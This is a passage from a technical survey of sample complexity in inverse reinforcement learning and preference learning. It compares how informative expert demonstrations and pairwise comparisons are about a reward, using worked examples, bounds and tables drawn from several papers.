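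The proof uses only one feature. Suppose a chatbot has a million possible prompts and can give a polite or a rude answer to each. The feature marks polite answers, and its weight in the reward, $\theta$, is between −1 and 1. If an optimal expert is polite on every prompt, $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert is rude on one prompt and polite on all the others, both answers must be optimal, so $\theta$ must be 0. A learner that has skipped even one prompt can't tell these cases apart, so it needs a million questions to estimate $\theta$.

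This result comes from assuming that the expert is always optimal. Under the definition of the feasible set, one rude answer in a million is conclusive evidence that the expert doesn't care about politeness at all, even though most people would consider it a slip.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the strict test with a graded one. They score a candidate reward $r$ by how much the expert would lose if $r$ were the true reward:

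$$\bar{\mathcal C}(r)=J^*(r)-J^{E}(r),$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the best achievable total under $r$ and $J^E(r)$ is the expert's. A score of 0 means that $r$ is in the feasible set. With $\theta=1$ and equally likely prompts, an expert who is rude once in a million prompts loses only 0.000001, so the reward for politeness passes easily.

The learner now takes a candidate reward and decides whether the expert's loss is below a chosen threshold, instead of describing a set of rewards. It does this by comparing the expert's average total under that reward with the best achievable total. For runs of 12 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 1,210 demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's average to within 1 (with $\delta=0.03$), regardless of the number of states, actions and features. Finding the best achievable total requires exploring the environment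 or already knowing it, but no further human data.

Lazzati and colleagues' method needs on the order of $H^3d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^5d(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ trial runs to score all linear rewards at once, leaving out logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on the number of states. The method uses the demonstrations to estimate the expert's average features, much as Abbeel and Ng's does.

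However, a low score doesn't make a reward safe to maximise. Lazzati and colleagues give an example in which someone slightly prefers a muffin to cake, hates soup, and always eats the muffin:

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Expert's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Nearly right | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Likes only soup | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Likes muffin and soup, hates cake | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

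The second and fourth rewards get the same score. A system that maximises the second serves cake and loses 0.01 of true reward, but one that maximises the fourth serves soup and loses 2. The demonstrations contain no evidence against the fourth reward, because they show only that the muffin is good. A system that copied the expert would serve the muffin.

### Experts who are not optimal

Worse experts can supply some of the missing information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds demonstrations from suboptimal experts to those from an optimal one, and assumes a limit on how much less reward each suboptimal expert earns than the optimal one. For example, a racing team can record test drivers and juniors as well as professionals.

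In the robot's flat, with the hall's reward at 1 and moving worth 0, the owner's demonstration sets no upper limit on the kitchen's reward. Suppose a flatmate always vacuums the hall three times, and we know that this earns at most 4 less than the owner's plan. The flatmate's total is 3 and the owner's is twice the kitchen's reward, so the kitchen's reward can't exceed 3.5. A second optimal owner would add nothing. The flatmate's demonstration helps because it differs from the owner's and we know a limit on how much less it earns.

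Using this information can take more data. For the optimal expert, the learner only needs to know whether an action ever occurs. For the other experts, it also needs to know how often, because the limit applies to their average loss. An action that one of them takes 1% of the time could be about a hundred times as bad as that limit. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the problem is never easier than with a single optimal expert, and that it can be much harder when the other experts take some actions rarely. Their lower bound on the data needed from these experts is inversely proportional to the probability of those rare actions.

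Knowing a limit on the expert's loss doesn't remove the dependence on the number of states $S$ either. Lazzati and colleagues extend the politeness argument to an expert whose loss is known to lie within a given range, and find that at least $S$ questions are still necessary.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume an optimal expert. For each demonstrator, they find the rewards under which that person falls short of optimal by at most a declared amount, then keep only the rewards common to all demonstrators. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. They bound how far a truly optimal policy could fall short under any reward in the set. The bound is small if the declared amounts are small and some mixture of the demonstrators visits situations about as often as the truly optimal policy does.

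A second result doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator. It requires that for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator loses nearly the declared amount under a correct reward, which rules the wrong one out. A finite number of demonstrators can meet this requirement. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which their first bound is as small as desired, while two standard methods that fit a single reward stay wrong by a fixed amount. One reason is that likelihood methods tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even if an optimal expert wouldn't do it.

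These guarantees assume each demonstrator's behaviour is known exactly, so they concern which demonstrators to observe and not how many recordings of each to collect. They also depend on demonstrators declaring their losses honestly. If the flatmate really loses 3 but declares a limit of 2, the set caps the kitchen's reward at 2.5 and excludes the true value of 3.

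## How many demonstrations are enough when the expert is noisy

An expert who makes mistakes at a known rate can reveal more about a reward than one who never does. When the expert makes such mistakes, the number of demonstrations that suffices to learn a linear reward grows in proportion to the number of weights, as it does for comparisons. But if the goal is only to do as well as the expert, a learner can need more demonstrations from a noisy expert than from a consistent one.

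### Learning from the frequency of mistakes

At the start of a run, where the gap between the robot owner's two actions is 2, the noisy owner moves to the kitchen 88% of the time and vacuums the hall 12% of the time. The ratio is about $e^2$, so a learner can recover the gap by counting how often the owner takes each action. It couldn't do this if the owner always moved to the kitchen.

Let $\beta$ be the amount of noise, so that the expert takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$. (This is not the $\beta$ that holds a chatbot near its starting model.) The usual large-sample formula gives the number of choices a learner must watch to measure a gap of 2 to within 0.1 (one standard error):

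| Noise $\beta$ | Better action taken | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 10,400 |
| 2 | 73% | 2,030 |
| 1 | 88% | 950 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1,420 |
| 0.2 | 99.995% | 88,000 |

The most informative owner would be right about 92% of the time, and the learner would need about 910 choices. It would need more from a more careful owner, who makes too few mistakes to count, or from a more careless one, whose choices are almost random and so have frequencies that barely depend on the gap. All these figures assume the learner knows $\beta$.

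### A bound that counts every possible run

Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis of comparisons to maximum-entropy IRL. In this model the expert picks a whole run with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a demonstration is a choice among all possible runs. They assume a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Their Lemma 6.1 bounds the squared error in the weights by

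$$C\,\frac{|\mathcal T|^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2 n},$$

where $|\mathcal T|$ is the largest number of possible runs from any starting state. The error counts each weight according to how much its feature differs between two possible runs, averaged over all pairs.

The vacuum has two actions and three steps, so there are 8 possible runs and the extra factor is 64. With 20 steps, there are about a million runs and the factor is about $10^{12}$, although the reward still has three weights. Zhu and colleagues note that $|\mathcal T|$ can be much larger than $d$, and suggest that splitting each demonstration into comparisons between runs might reduce the dependence on $|\mathcal T|$. Their version for single actions replaces $|\mathcal T|^2$ with the squared number of actions, but it requires the long-run value $Q$ to be linear in the features, and it learns $Q$ instead of the reward.

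### The min-max loss and its curvature

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a bound without the number of runs. In their model, the expert maximises the total reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy of the choices, which measures how random they are. In a deterministic environment with $\beta=1$, this gives the same probabilities for whole runs as the model in Lemma 6.1. Let $J^\star(\theta)$ be the highest achievable value of reward plus entropy bonus under weights $\theta$, and $\hat\phi$ the average feature totals in the demonstrations. The learner minimises the min-max loss

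$$\hat L(\theta)=J^\star(\theta)-\theta\cdot\hat\phi,$$

which is the gap between the best achievable value and the reward that the demonstrations earn. The name comes from minimising over rewards a quantity that already contains a maximum over policies.

A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any optimal expert, no longer fits. Under that reward the best policy acts at random and collects the full entropy bonus, so with $\beta=1$ the vacuum's loss would be $3\ln2\approx2.1$, compared with about 0.8 at the true weights when there are plenty of demonstrations.

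The slope of the loss is the difference between the feature totals of the best policy for $\theta$ and those in the demonstrations. At the minimum the totals match, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. But here the weights also determine how often the expert should make each mistake, so matching the totals can also determine the weights, whereas demonstrations from an optimal expert leave a whole feasible set of rewards.

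The precision of the estimate depends on the curvature of the loss. In a deterministic environment with a correct model, the curvature matrix $M$ is the covariance of the expert's feature totals divided by $\beta$. If the expert's runs are nearly identical, their feature totals vary very little, so the loss is nearly flat and a small sampling error shifts its minimum a long way.

For the vacuum, fixing the weight for moving at 0 leaves two weights to learn. With $\beta=1$, the owner chooses the best of the 8 runs 79% of the time. According to large-sample theory, measuring the kitchen's weight to within 0.1 then takes about 1,430 demonstrations, and measuring the hall's takes about 1,040. If the noise were half as large, the owner would choose the best run 98% of the time, and measuring the kitchen's weight as precisely would take about 6,800 demonstrations.

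### Effective dimension and the rate

The number of demonstrations depends on the effective dimension,

$$d_\star=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma M^{-1}),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the feature totals in the demonstrations. It compares the noise in the data with the curvature of the loss, added up over all directions. In a deterministic environment with a correct model of the expert, it equals $\beta d$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.4 bounds the squared error in the weights, measured in units of the curvature, by a constant times

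$$\frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

plus a term that shrinks as $1/n^2$.

As in the proof of Lemma 3.1, sampling error tilts the loss, and curvature limits how far this can move the minimum. Here, however, the curvature changes with the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that its relative change is limited over short distances, so the curvature is roughly constant near the true weights.

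The estimate has to be inside that region first, so the theorem applies only above a minimum sample size. In the deterministic case, this minimum grows in proportion to $d$ and to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature in the flattest direction. For the vacuum, with a 5% chance of failure, the minimum is about 124,000 demonstrations using the constants in the proof. That is far above the 1,430 from large-sample theory, so the theorem doesn't cover the sample sizes that would probably be enough in this example. A second version has no minimum, but its bound has an extra factor that grows with the range of the rewards.

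Neither version contains Zhu and colleagues' $|\mathcal T|^2$, and their measure of error doesn't require it either. If two runs can differ in reward by at most $R$, a noisy expert with $\beta=1$ gives every run a probability of at least $e^{-R}/|\mathcal T|$. Zhu and colleagues average the squared error over all runs, so their average can't exceed $e^R$ times the same average over the expert's runs. Above the minimum sample size, their squared error is therefore at most of order $e^R d/n$, however many runs are possible. Large reward gaps still increase the amount of data needed, as they do for comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound doesn't show this effect explicitly because its measure of error gives little weight to directions with little curvature.

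They also prove a lower bound. Even if the learner already knows the weights to within a small neighbourhood, any method has a squared error of at least order $\beta d/n$ with probability at least one half, for some true weights in that neighbourhood and all large enough $n$. The proof extends the argument about two similar coins to at least $8^d$ similar weight vectors. Identifying one of them takes an amount of information proportional to $d$, and each demonstration supplies only a little. The lower bound matches the upper bound's rate in a deterministic environment with a correct model, but the constants in the proofs make the two bounds differ by a factor of roughly 100,000.

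### Luck in the environment

In a random environment, the expert's results depend partly on luck, which the min-max loss counts as noise. Suppose the kitchen door sticks and opens on only one try in ten, and an owner who is nearly indifferent to the kitchen tries the door once in half of the runs. In 100 demonstrations, there are about 50 tries but only about 5 arrivals in the kitchen. The feature totals count the arrivals, which typically vary by about 44% from one set of 100 demonstrations to another. The number of tries, which directly records the owner's choices, varies by only 10%.

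A learner can fit the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the expert's recorded actions most probable given the situations in which they occurred. In this example, the effective dimension is 1 for maximum likelihood and 19 for the min-max method (with $\beta=1$), so the min-max method needs about 19 times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy. In general, the effective dimension for maximum likelihood is $d$ when the model is correct, while luck adds a further term for the min-max method.

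However, maximum likelihood can be hard to compute. The min-max loss is always convex, so a method that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. The maximum likelihood loss may not be convex when the environment is random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step example in which two settings of the weights have losses of 1.29 and 1.48, but the setting halfway between them has a loss of 1.64. A downhill method that starts near the worse setting may never find the better one.

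The difficulty disappears when the environment is deterministic, because the two losses are then the same up to a constant factor. For stochastic environments, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any IRL method can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute, even with a small table of states. They expect maximum likelihood to close the statistical gap, but have proved a rate only for how closely its policy reproduces the expert's behaviour, not for how accurately it estimates the weights.

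### Copying the expert instead

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the simplest alternative, behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the expert's recorded actions by maximum likelihood, without estimating a reward or knowing how the environment works. If the logarithms of the policy's probabilities are linear in $d$ features, up to normalisation, the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the learner's and the expert's runs shrinks as $d/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The Hellinger distance measures how different two probability distributions are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method has the same rate in the deterministic case, so knowing the environment does not by itself reduce the number of demonstrations needed here.

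In terms of reward, an expert's noise makes copying slower. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the policy class is finite, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss relative to the expert is at most

$$\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. For a noisy expert, the leading term is of order

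$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's choices make the total reward vary. Cutting the loss tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many demonstrations of a consistent expert, but a hundred times as many of a noisy one. A consistent expert's action needs to be seen only once in each situation, while a noisy expert's frequencies have to be estimated. Foster and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable in the worst case.

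For a consistent expert, Foster and colleagues' bound on the loss from behaviour cloning doesn't grow with the length of the task, as long as $R$ and the size of the policy class stay fixed. Earlier bounds grew with $RH$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and researchers had long expected copying to do badly in long tasks because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes. Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor of $H$ by asking whether the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If it does, the loss can't exceed $R$, however many mistakes follow. They tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the loss stayed about the same or fell slightly as the runs became longer.

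Inferring a reward saves demonstrations when the reward is much simpler than the behaviour, as in the building with 1,000 rooms. If the same two unknown weights determine how likely a noisy owner is to vacuum in each room, the rates above suggest that copying takes about 500 times as many demonstrations as inferring the reward, ignoring constants. This advantage comes from a map of the building, which lets the reward learner calculate what the owner would do in rooms that appear in no demonstration.

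Reward inference has no such advantage for a chatbot that gives one complete response to each prompt. In this setting, the noisy expert's response probabilities depend on the same $d$ weights as the reward, so copying and reward inference fit the same model. Copying needs fewer demonstrations when the expert has a simple policy that no reward in the learner's class would produce.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that behaviour cloning is a kind of reward inference. Any copied policy $p$ is the best noisy policy for the reward $\beta\log p(a\mid s)$, so finding the policy amounts to finding this reward. But under this reward, every room has a future value of zero, however the doors work. So if the copied policy tries the kitchen door 83% of the time at the start of a run, as the owner in the min-max example does, it will keep doing so after someone locks the door.

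### Rewards that one environment hides

An inferred reward may not transfer to a new environment either. If the kitchen door is always shut, no run includes vacuuming the kitchen, so the kitchen's weight has no effect on behaviour. The loss is flat in that direction, and more demonstrations would add no information about the weight. Potential shaping also produces flat directions when the features allow it.

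Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in a direction with zero curvature. These directions depend on the environment and the features, but not on the true weights. Someone who knows how the environment works can therefore find them before collecting any demonstrations, for example by calculating the curvature for a policy that acts at random.

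Demonstrations in a second environment can supply the missing information. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose environments when they are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

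Their learner first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly asks for demonstrations in the environment with the greatest information gain. The gain is high when an environment has strong curvature in directions where the demonstrations so far have provided little. For example, if the learner has seen the owner only in flats where the kitchen door is shut, a flat where it is open has a large gain.

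Let $n$ be the number of rounds, $b$ the number of demonstrations per round, and $d_U$ the number of independent reward directions that the available environments reveal between them. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in the worst available environment is at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nb},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The loss is inversely proportional to the total number of demonstrations, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. Their guarantee for taking the environments in turn has the number of environments in place of $d_U$, so with 100 environments and 10 directions it is ten times as large.

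This rate and the slower $1/\sqrt n$ rate for copying a noisy expert apply to different losses. Villin and colleagues include the entropy bonus, so the expert's noisy policy is optimal. Near a maximum, a small error in the weights causes a loss roughly proportional to its square. Without the bonus, a noisy policy isn't at a maximum, and the loss can be proportional to the error itself.

The theorem requires that the number of demonstrations per round be at most $d_\star H^2/\beta$ and that the warm-up take up at most half of the rounds. The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose runs have ten steps, there are ten directions to learn, the features at each step have length at most 1, and $\beta=1$. With one demonstration per round and a 5% chance of failure, the warm-up would take more than 20 million demonstrations even if every environment had as much curvature as these assumptions allow.

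If the learned reward is used in an environment outside the original set, the bound has an extra term for the reward directions that none of the original environments revealed. More demonstrations cannot reduce this term.

### Up to five times fewer demonstrations

Villin and colleagues' experiments used simulated experts who followed the assumed noise model exactly. In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with 49 positions each, some of them impossible to solve. Choosing the most informative maze, without a warm-up, reached the same worst-case loss with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. However, the theorem doesn't cover this version of the method. The version with a warm-up used a third of its demonstrations on the warm-up and caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

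The method often picked unsolvable mazes. If the expert can't reach any goal and wanders evenly around the rest of an open maze, the learner can infer that no reachable position is better than another. A successful demonstration may be less informative about those positions, since the expert spends most of it heading for a goal.

In another experiment, each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten random environments with 20 states. Villin and colleagues then tested the results in 1,000 new environments. In one kind of set, all ten environments differed from each other by about the same amount. In the other, some were nearly alike and others were isolated. The table gives the worst loss in the new environments, multiplied by 100:

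| Method | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative environment, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Most informative environment after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inference in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments helped most in the uneven set, where taking them in turn wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates. The choice barely mattered in the even set, and in a further test with equivalent environments, all the methods performed similarly on the original set. With demonstrations from only one environment, inferring a reward transferred worse than copying the expert. Learning a reward had an advantage only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

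### Demonstrators of any quality

Mistakes are informative only if the learner knows how they arise. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, don't assume this knowledge and allow demonstrators of any quality. The learner sees one demonstrated answer per prompt and has a list of $N$ candidate rewards between 0 and 1, but doesn't know which one will be used to score its answers. It aims to earn an average reward at most $\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator's and doesn't have to identify the reward.

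If the learner gives one answer to each prompt, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case is of order

$$\frac{\log N+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If it may give $k\ge2$ answers and the best one counts, this falls to

$$\frac1\varepsilon\left(\frac{\log N}{\log k}+\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

For 1,000 candidate rewards, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formulas without constants give about 99,000 demonstrations for one answer and 600 for ten.

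Chakraborty and Ma explain the difference with a prompt that has two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Suppose the demonstrator gives the right answer 52% of the time. A learner that guesses at random is right 50% of the time, so to get within 0.01 of the demonstrator it has to work out which answer is slightly more common. Doing that with 95% confidence takes well over a thousand demonstrations. A learner that is allowed two answers can give both, so it always includes the right one without any demonstrations.

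For larger problems, their method keeps a weight for each candidate reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, it picks answers one at a time, choosing each to satisfy the greatest total weight of rewards that the earlier answers missed. A reward gains weight if the demonstration satisfies it but none of the learner's answers do. If the learner satisfies a reward that the demonstration missed, that reward loses weight but stays on the list, so one bad demonstration can't rule out the true reward.

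Joshi and colleagues had already shown that an optimal demonstrator removes the $1/\varepsilon^2$ even for a single answer. For two or more answers, the worst-case rate is the same whether the demonstrator is optimal or poor. Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter test in which one policy must match the demonstrator under all $N$ rewards at once. Allowing two answers still reduces $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$, but when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/k$, allowing more answers no longer reduces the $\log N$ term.

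The saving depends on someone who can pick the best answer, and Chakraborty and Ma assume this selection is perfect. The comparison also favours the learner, because it compares the learner's best of $k$ answers with the demonstrator's single answer.

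## What one comparison and one demonstration each reveal about the same reward

The bounds for comparisons and for demonstrations come from different problems, so their sizes don't show which kind of data is more informative. A fairer test puts both kinds on one small problem. A person faces a single situation with a few possible actions, worth $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on, and follows the exponential choice rule. In a demonstration, the person chooses among all the actions and takes action $i$ with probability

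$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}.$$

In a comparison, someone else picks two of the actions, and the person chooses between them by the same rule, which for two actions is the Bradley–Terry model.

### Information per data point

Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data depends on an unknown quantity. It is the variance of the derivative of a choice's log probability with respect to that quantity, taken over all the choices the person might make. When the number of data points $n$ is large, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately the inverse of the information divided by $n$. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies this theory to reward models, illustrates low information with a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

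For a comparison of actions $i$ and $j$, the unknown is the gap $r_i-r_j$. The derivative is the actual outcome (1 or 0) minus its probability, and its variance is the familiar $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the chance that $i$ wins. That chance is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, so if this pair comes up in a share $q$ of the comparisons, the information per comparison is

$$q\,\frac{p_ip_j}{(p_i+p_j)^2}.$$

A demonstration bears on all the gaps at once. Suppose the rewards shift slightly, each action's by an amount proportional to some number $v_i$. The derivative is then $v$ for the chosen action minus the average of $v$ over the person's choices, and its variance is

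$$\sum_{i<j}p_ip_j\,(v_i-v_j)^2.$$

For a demonstration, each pair contributes $p_ip_j$ times the square of the change in its gap. Comparisons give a sum of the same form, with the expression above in place of $p_ip_j$. So a comparison puts more weight on a pair than a demonstration does when $q$ exceeds $(p_i+p_j)^2$.

If three actions have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the person demonstrates the best one with probability 0.665, the middle one with probability 0.245 and the worst with probability 0.090. If each pair comes up equally often, $q$ is 1/3 for every pair. The threshold is 0.83 for best against middle, 0.57 for best against worst and 0.11 for middle against worst. Only the last threshold is below 1/3, so comparisons put more weight than demonstrations only on middle against worst.

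Evidence about two gaps is also indirect evidence about the third, so the weights alone don't determine how precisely each gap can be estimated. Inverting the whole information matrix accounts for this indirect evidence. For demonstrations, the variance of a gap is $1/p_i+1/p_j$, because the estimated gap is the logarithm of the ratio of two counts. The table gives the variance for each gap before dividing by the number of data points, along with the figures for rewards of 10, 5 and 0.

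| Gap | Demonstrations (2, 1, 0) | Comparisons (2, 1, 0) | Demonstrations (10, 5, 0) | Comparisons (10, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus middle | 5.6 | 11.3 | 150 | 448 |
| Best minus worst | 12.6 | 14.8 | 22,200 | 890 |
| Middle minus worst | 15.2 | 11.3 | 22,300 | 448 |

These figures are calculated from the two likelihoods, not measured in an experiment. They assume a large sample and a person who follows the rule exactly. With 1,000 data points and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the standard error of the gap between the top two rewards is 0.075 for demonstrations and 0.106 for comparisons.

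People take better actions more often, so a learner gets good estimates of those actions from demonstrations and poor estimates of the rest. Comparisons give information about whichever options people are shown. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there is about an even chance that 100 demonstrations all show the best action. This is enough if the learner only needs to take that action. But if the action later becomes unavailable, the learner can't tell which of the other two is better, while a single comparison between them would have given the right answer 99.3% of the time.

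The two formulas also imply that, in large samples, one demonstration carries the same information as comparing each pair of actions $(p_i+p_j)^2$ times. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the total is about 1.5 comparisons. For a nearly perfect chooser with $K$ actions, it approaches $K-1$ comparisons, one between the best action and each of the others. This is the star design that Shah and colleagues found efficient, with the best action at the centre, except that here one action is much more likely to be chosen in nearly all the comparisons.

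Whoever picks the pairs can also concentrate the comparisons on one gap. If every comparison were between the best and middle actions, the variance of the estimated gap would be 5.1, slightly lower than the 5.6 for demonstrations, but the data would contain no information about the worst action.

### Reliable and unreliable people

This freedom to choose the pair matters most when people choose almost at random. Suppose one weight is unknown, and its feature is 1 for one of ten actions, −1 for another and 0 for the other eight. An almost random demonstrator picks one of those eight 80% of the time, which reveals almost nothing about the weight. A comparison between the first two actions carries five times as much information as a demonstration. When only one weight is unknown and the person chooses nearly at random, the best comparison is always at least as informative as a demonstration,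 because the variance of a set of numbers can't exceed a quarter of their squared range.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found this pattern in simulated grid worlds where a robot could ask for the most informative demonstration or comparison. Demonstrations gave more information when the simulated human was highly reliable, but comparisons gave more when the human was very noisy, even with the same noise level for both types of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues had expected demonstrations to be more informative at every noise level, since a demonstration is a choice from a larger set of options, and they too attribute the result to the uninformative options in that set.

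When people are reliable, a demonstration reveals more than a comparison at the start of learning because it selects from more options. If eight actions are equally likely to be the favourite, one error-free demonstration identifies it and gives three bits of information, while the answer to a comparison gives at most one. Fisher information doesn't capture this advantage, because it describes how estimates sharpen once there is plenty of data, and it is zero for both kinds of feedback when the person never errs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found that in their grid worlds demonstrations gave a lot of information early and then levelled off, while comparisons gave it more slowly but ended up giving more.

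### The same rate on two different scales

In the linear case, the squared error in the weights is of order $d/n$ for both comparisons and noisy demonstrations. This is almost true by definition, because the average error in large samples, measured in units of the information matrix, is the number of unknowns divided by $n$, whatever the data. The three actions have two unknown gaps, since adding a constant to all the rewards changes nothing, so multiplying each variance in the table by the weight of its pair and adding the results gives exactly 2 in every column.

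As in the earlier bounds, the information matrix for comparisons averages over the pairs shown, while the one for demonstrations is the covariance of the features over the person's own choices. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the corresponding covariance formula for language models, which averages over the responses the model tends to produce.

Suppose an expert writer invents a citation in one answer out of 10,000. If an estimate from the expert's answers is off by 10 in the weight for invented citations, this adds only 0.01 to the squared error. If exactly one answer has an invented citation in half of the pairs in a set of comparisons, the same mistake adds 50 to the squared error in Zhu and colleagues' measure. A bound of $d/n$ for demonstrations can therefore allow very different mistakes from a bound of $d/n$ for comparisons.

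The next table restates the main bounds as the number of data points needed for an error of $\varepsilon$, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors.

| What $\varepsilon$ limits | What is counted | Main assumptions | Number needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs | Comparisons | Linear reward, Bradley–Terry | $d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ | Zhu and colleagues |
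| Reward lost compared with the best policy | Comparisons | The same, with coverage $\Lambda$ and a pessimistic learner | $\Lambda^2d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ | Zhu and colleagues |
| Reward lost compared with the best policy | Comparisons chosen during training | Win rates linear in features, best policy near the starting model | $dR_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$ | Chen and colleagues (SE-POPO) |
| Reward lost compared with the expert | Demonstrations | Linear reward, known environment | $T^2\ln d/\varepsilon^2$ | Syed and Schapire |
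| Distance between the true and estimated sets of rewards | Queries, mostly about the environment | Optimal expert, finite states and actions | $H^3SA(S+\log\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | Metelli and colleagues |
| Error in the weights, in units of the loss's curvature | Demonstrations | Linear reward, noisy expert, known deterministic environment | $\beta d/\varepsilon^2$ | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour |
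| Reward lost compared with the expert | Demonstrations | Consistent expert, $N$ candidate policies | $R\log N/\varepsilon$ | Foster and colleagues |
| Reward lost compared with the expert | Demonstrations | Noisy expert, $N$ candidate policies | $\sigma^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$ | Foster and colleagues |

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the choice curve, and $T$ is the effective length of a run, which equals $1/(1 - \text{discount factor})$.

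Most of these rows have different targets, so they can't be ranked. The exception is when the expert is optimal, because reward lost relative to the expert is then also reward lost relative to the best policy. In that case, demonstrations have a large advantage when there are thousands of features, because the number needed grows with $\ln d$ instead of $d$. But the demonstrator must already do the task as well as possible, which comparisons don't require.

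### Tasks with several steps

In a task with several steps, a demonstration is a series of choices. The robot vacuum's owner makes three choices in each run, each between two actions, so a run could carry up to three bits. But the noisy owner is fairly predictable, so a run carries about 1.2 bits on average. A comparison of two runs carries at most one bit, however long the runs are.

The same calculation as before works for whole runs. Suppose the weight for moving is known to be 0, and someone shows the noisy owner pairs of runs, drawing equally often from all 28 pairs that the 8 possible runs can form. The table compares this with the figures for demonstrations, for a standard error of 0.1:

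| Weight | Demonstrations needed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming the kitchen | 1,430 | 3,200 |
| Vacuuming the hall | 1,040 | 660 |

Demonstrations are again better for what the owner usually does, and comparisons for what the owner usually avoids.

However, the demonstrations are only this informative to a learner who knows how the flat works. To judge what a run reveals, the learner must know which other runs were possible. If the kitchen door was shut and the learner doesn't know it, three steps of vacuuming the hall look like evidence that the owner doesn't care about the kitchen. Two recorded runs, on the other hand, already contain everything the learner needs to estimate the weights from a comparison. (It still has to know the environment to turn those weights into a plan, and Zhu and colleagues assume that it does.)

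The same difficulty arises in a single step. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that this model of demonstrations is limited because the learner has to know all the actions the demonstrator was choosing from. If the vacuum can also mop but its owner has never found the button, the learner will conclude that the owner dislikes mopping. When the reward is built from shared features, the learner also misjudges other actions that have features in common with mopping.

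### Effort and skill

A demonstration and a comparison take different amounts of work. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a demonstration is worth about two comparisons for measuring the gap between best and middle, and three quarters of a comparison for the gap between middle and worst. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, it is worth three comparisons for the first gap and a fiftieth of one for the second. In these examples, even if the only aim is to measure the first gap, comparisons are the better use of time once a demonstration takes more than two or three times as long. Zeng and colleagues say that demonstrations for language models typically cost more than preference data, but they don't give a ratio.

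Demonstrating can also be harder to do well than comparing. Suppose the person's demonstrations depend only half as strongly on the rewards as their comparisons do, as if every gap were half as large. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the variance for demonstrations rises from 5.6 to 20.9 for the gap between best and middle, and from 15.2 to 34.5 for the gap between middle and worst. Comparisons are now better for both gaps, with a variance of 11.3. In the extreme case, someone who can't play the violin can still tell which of two performances is better, but their own playing would reveal almost nothing about what they like.

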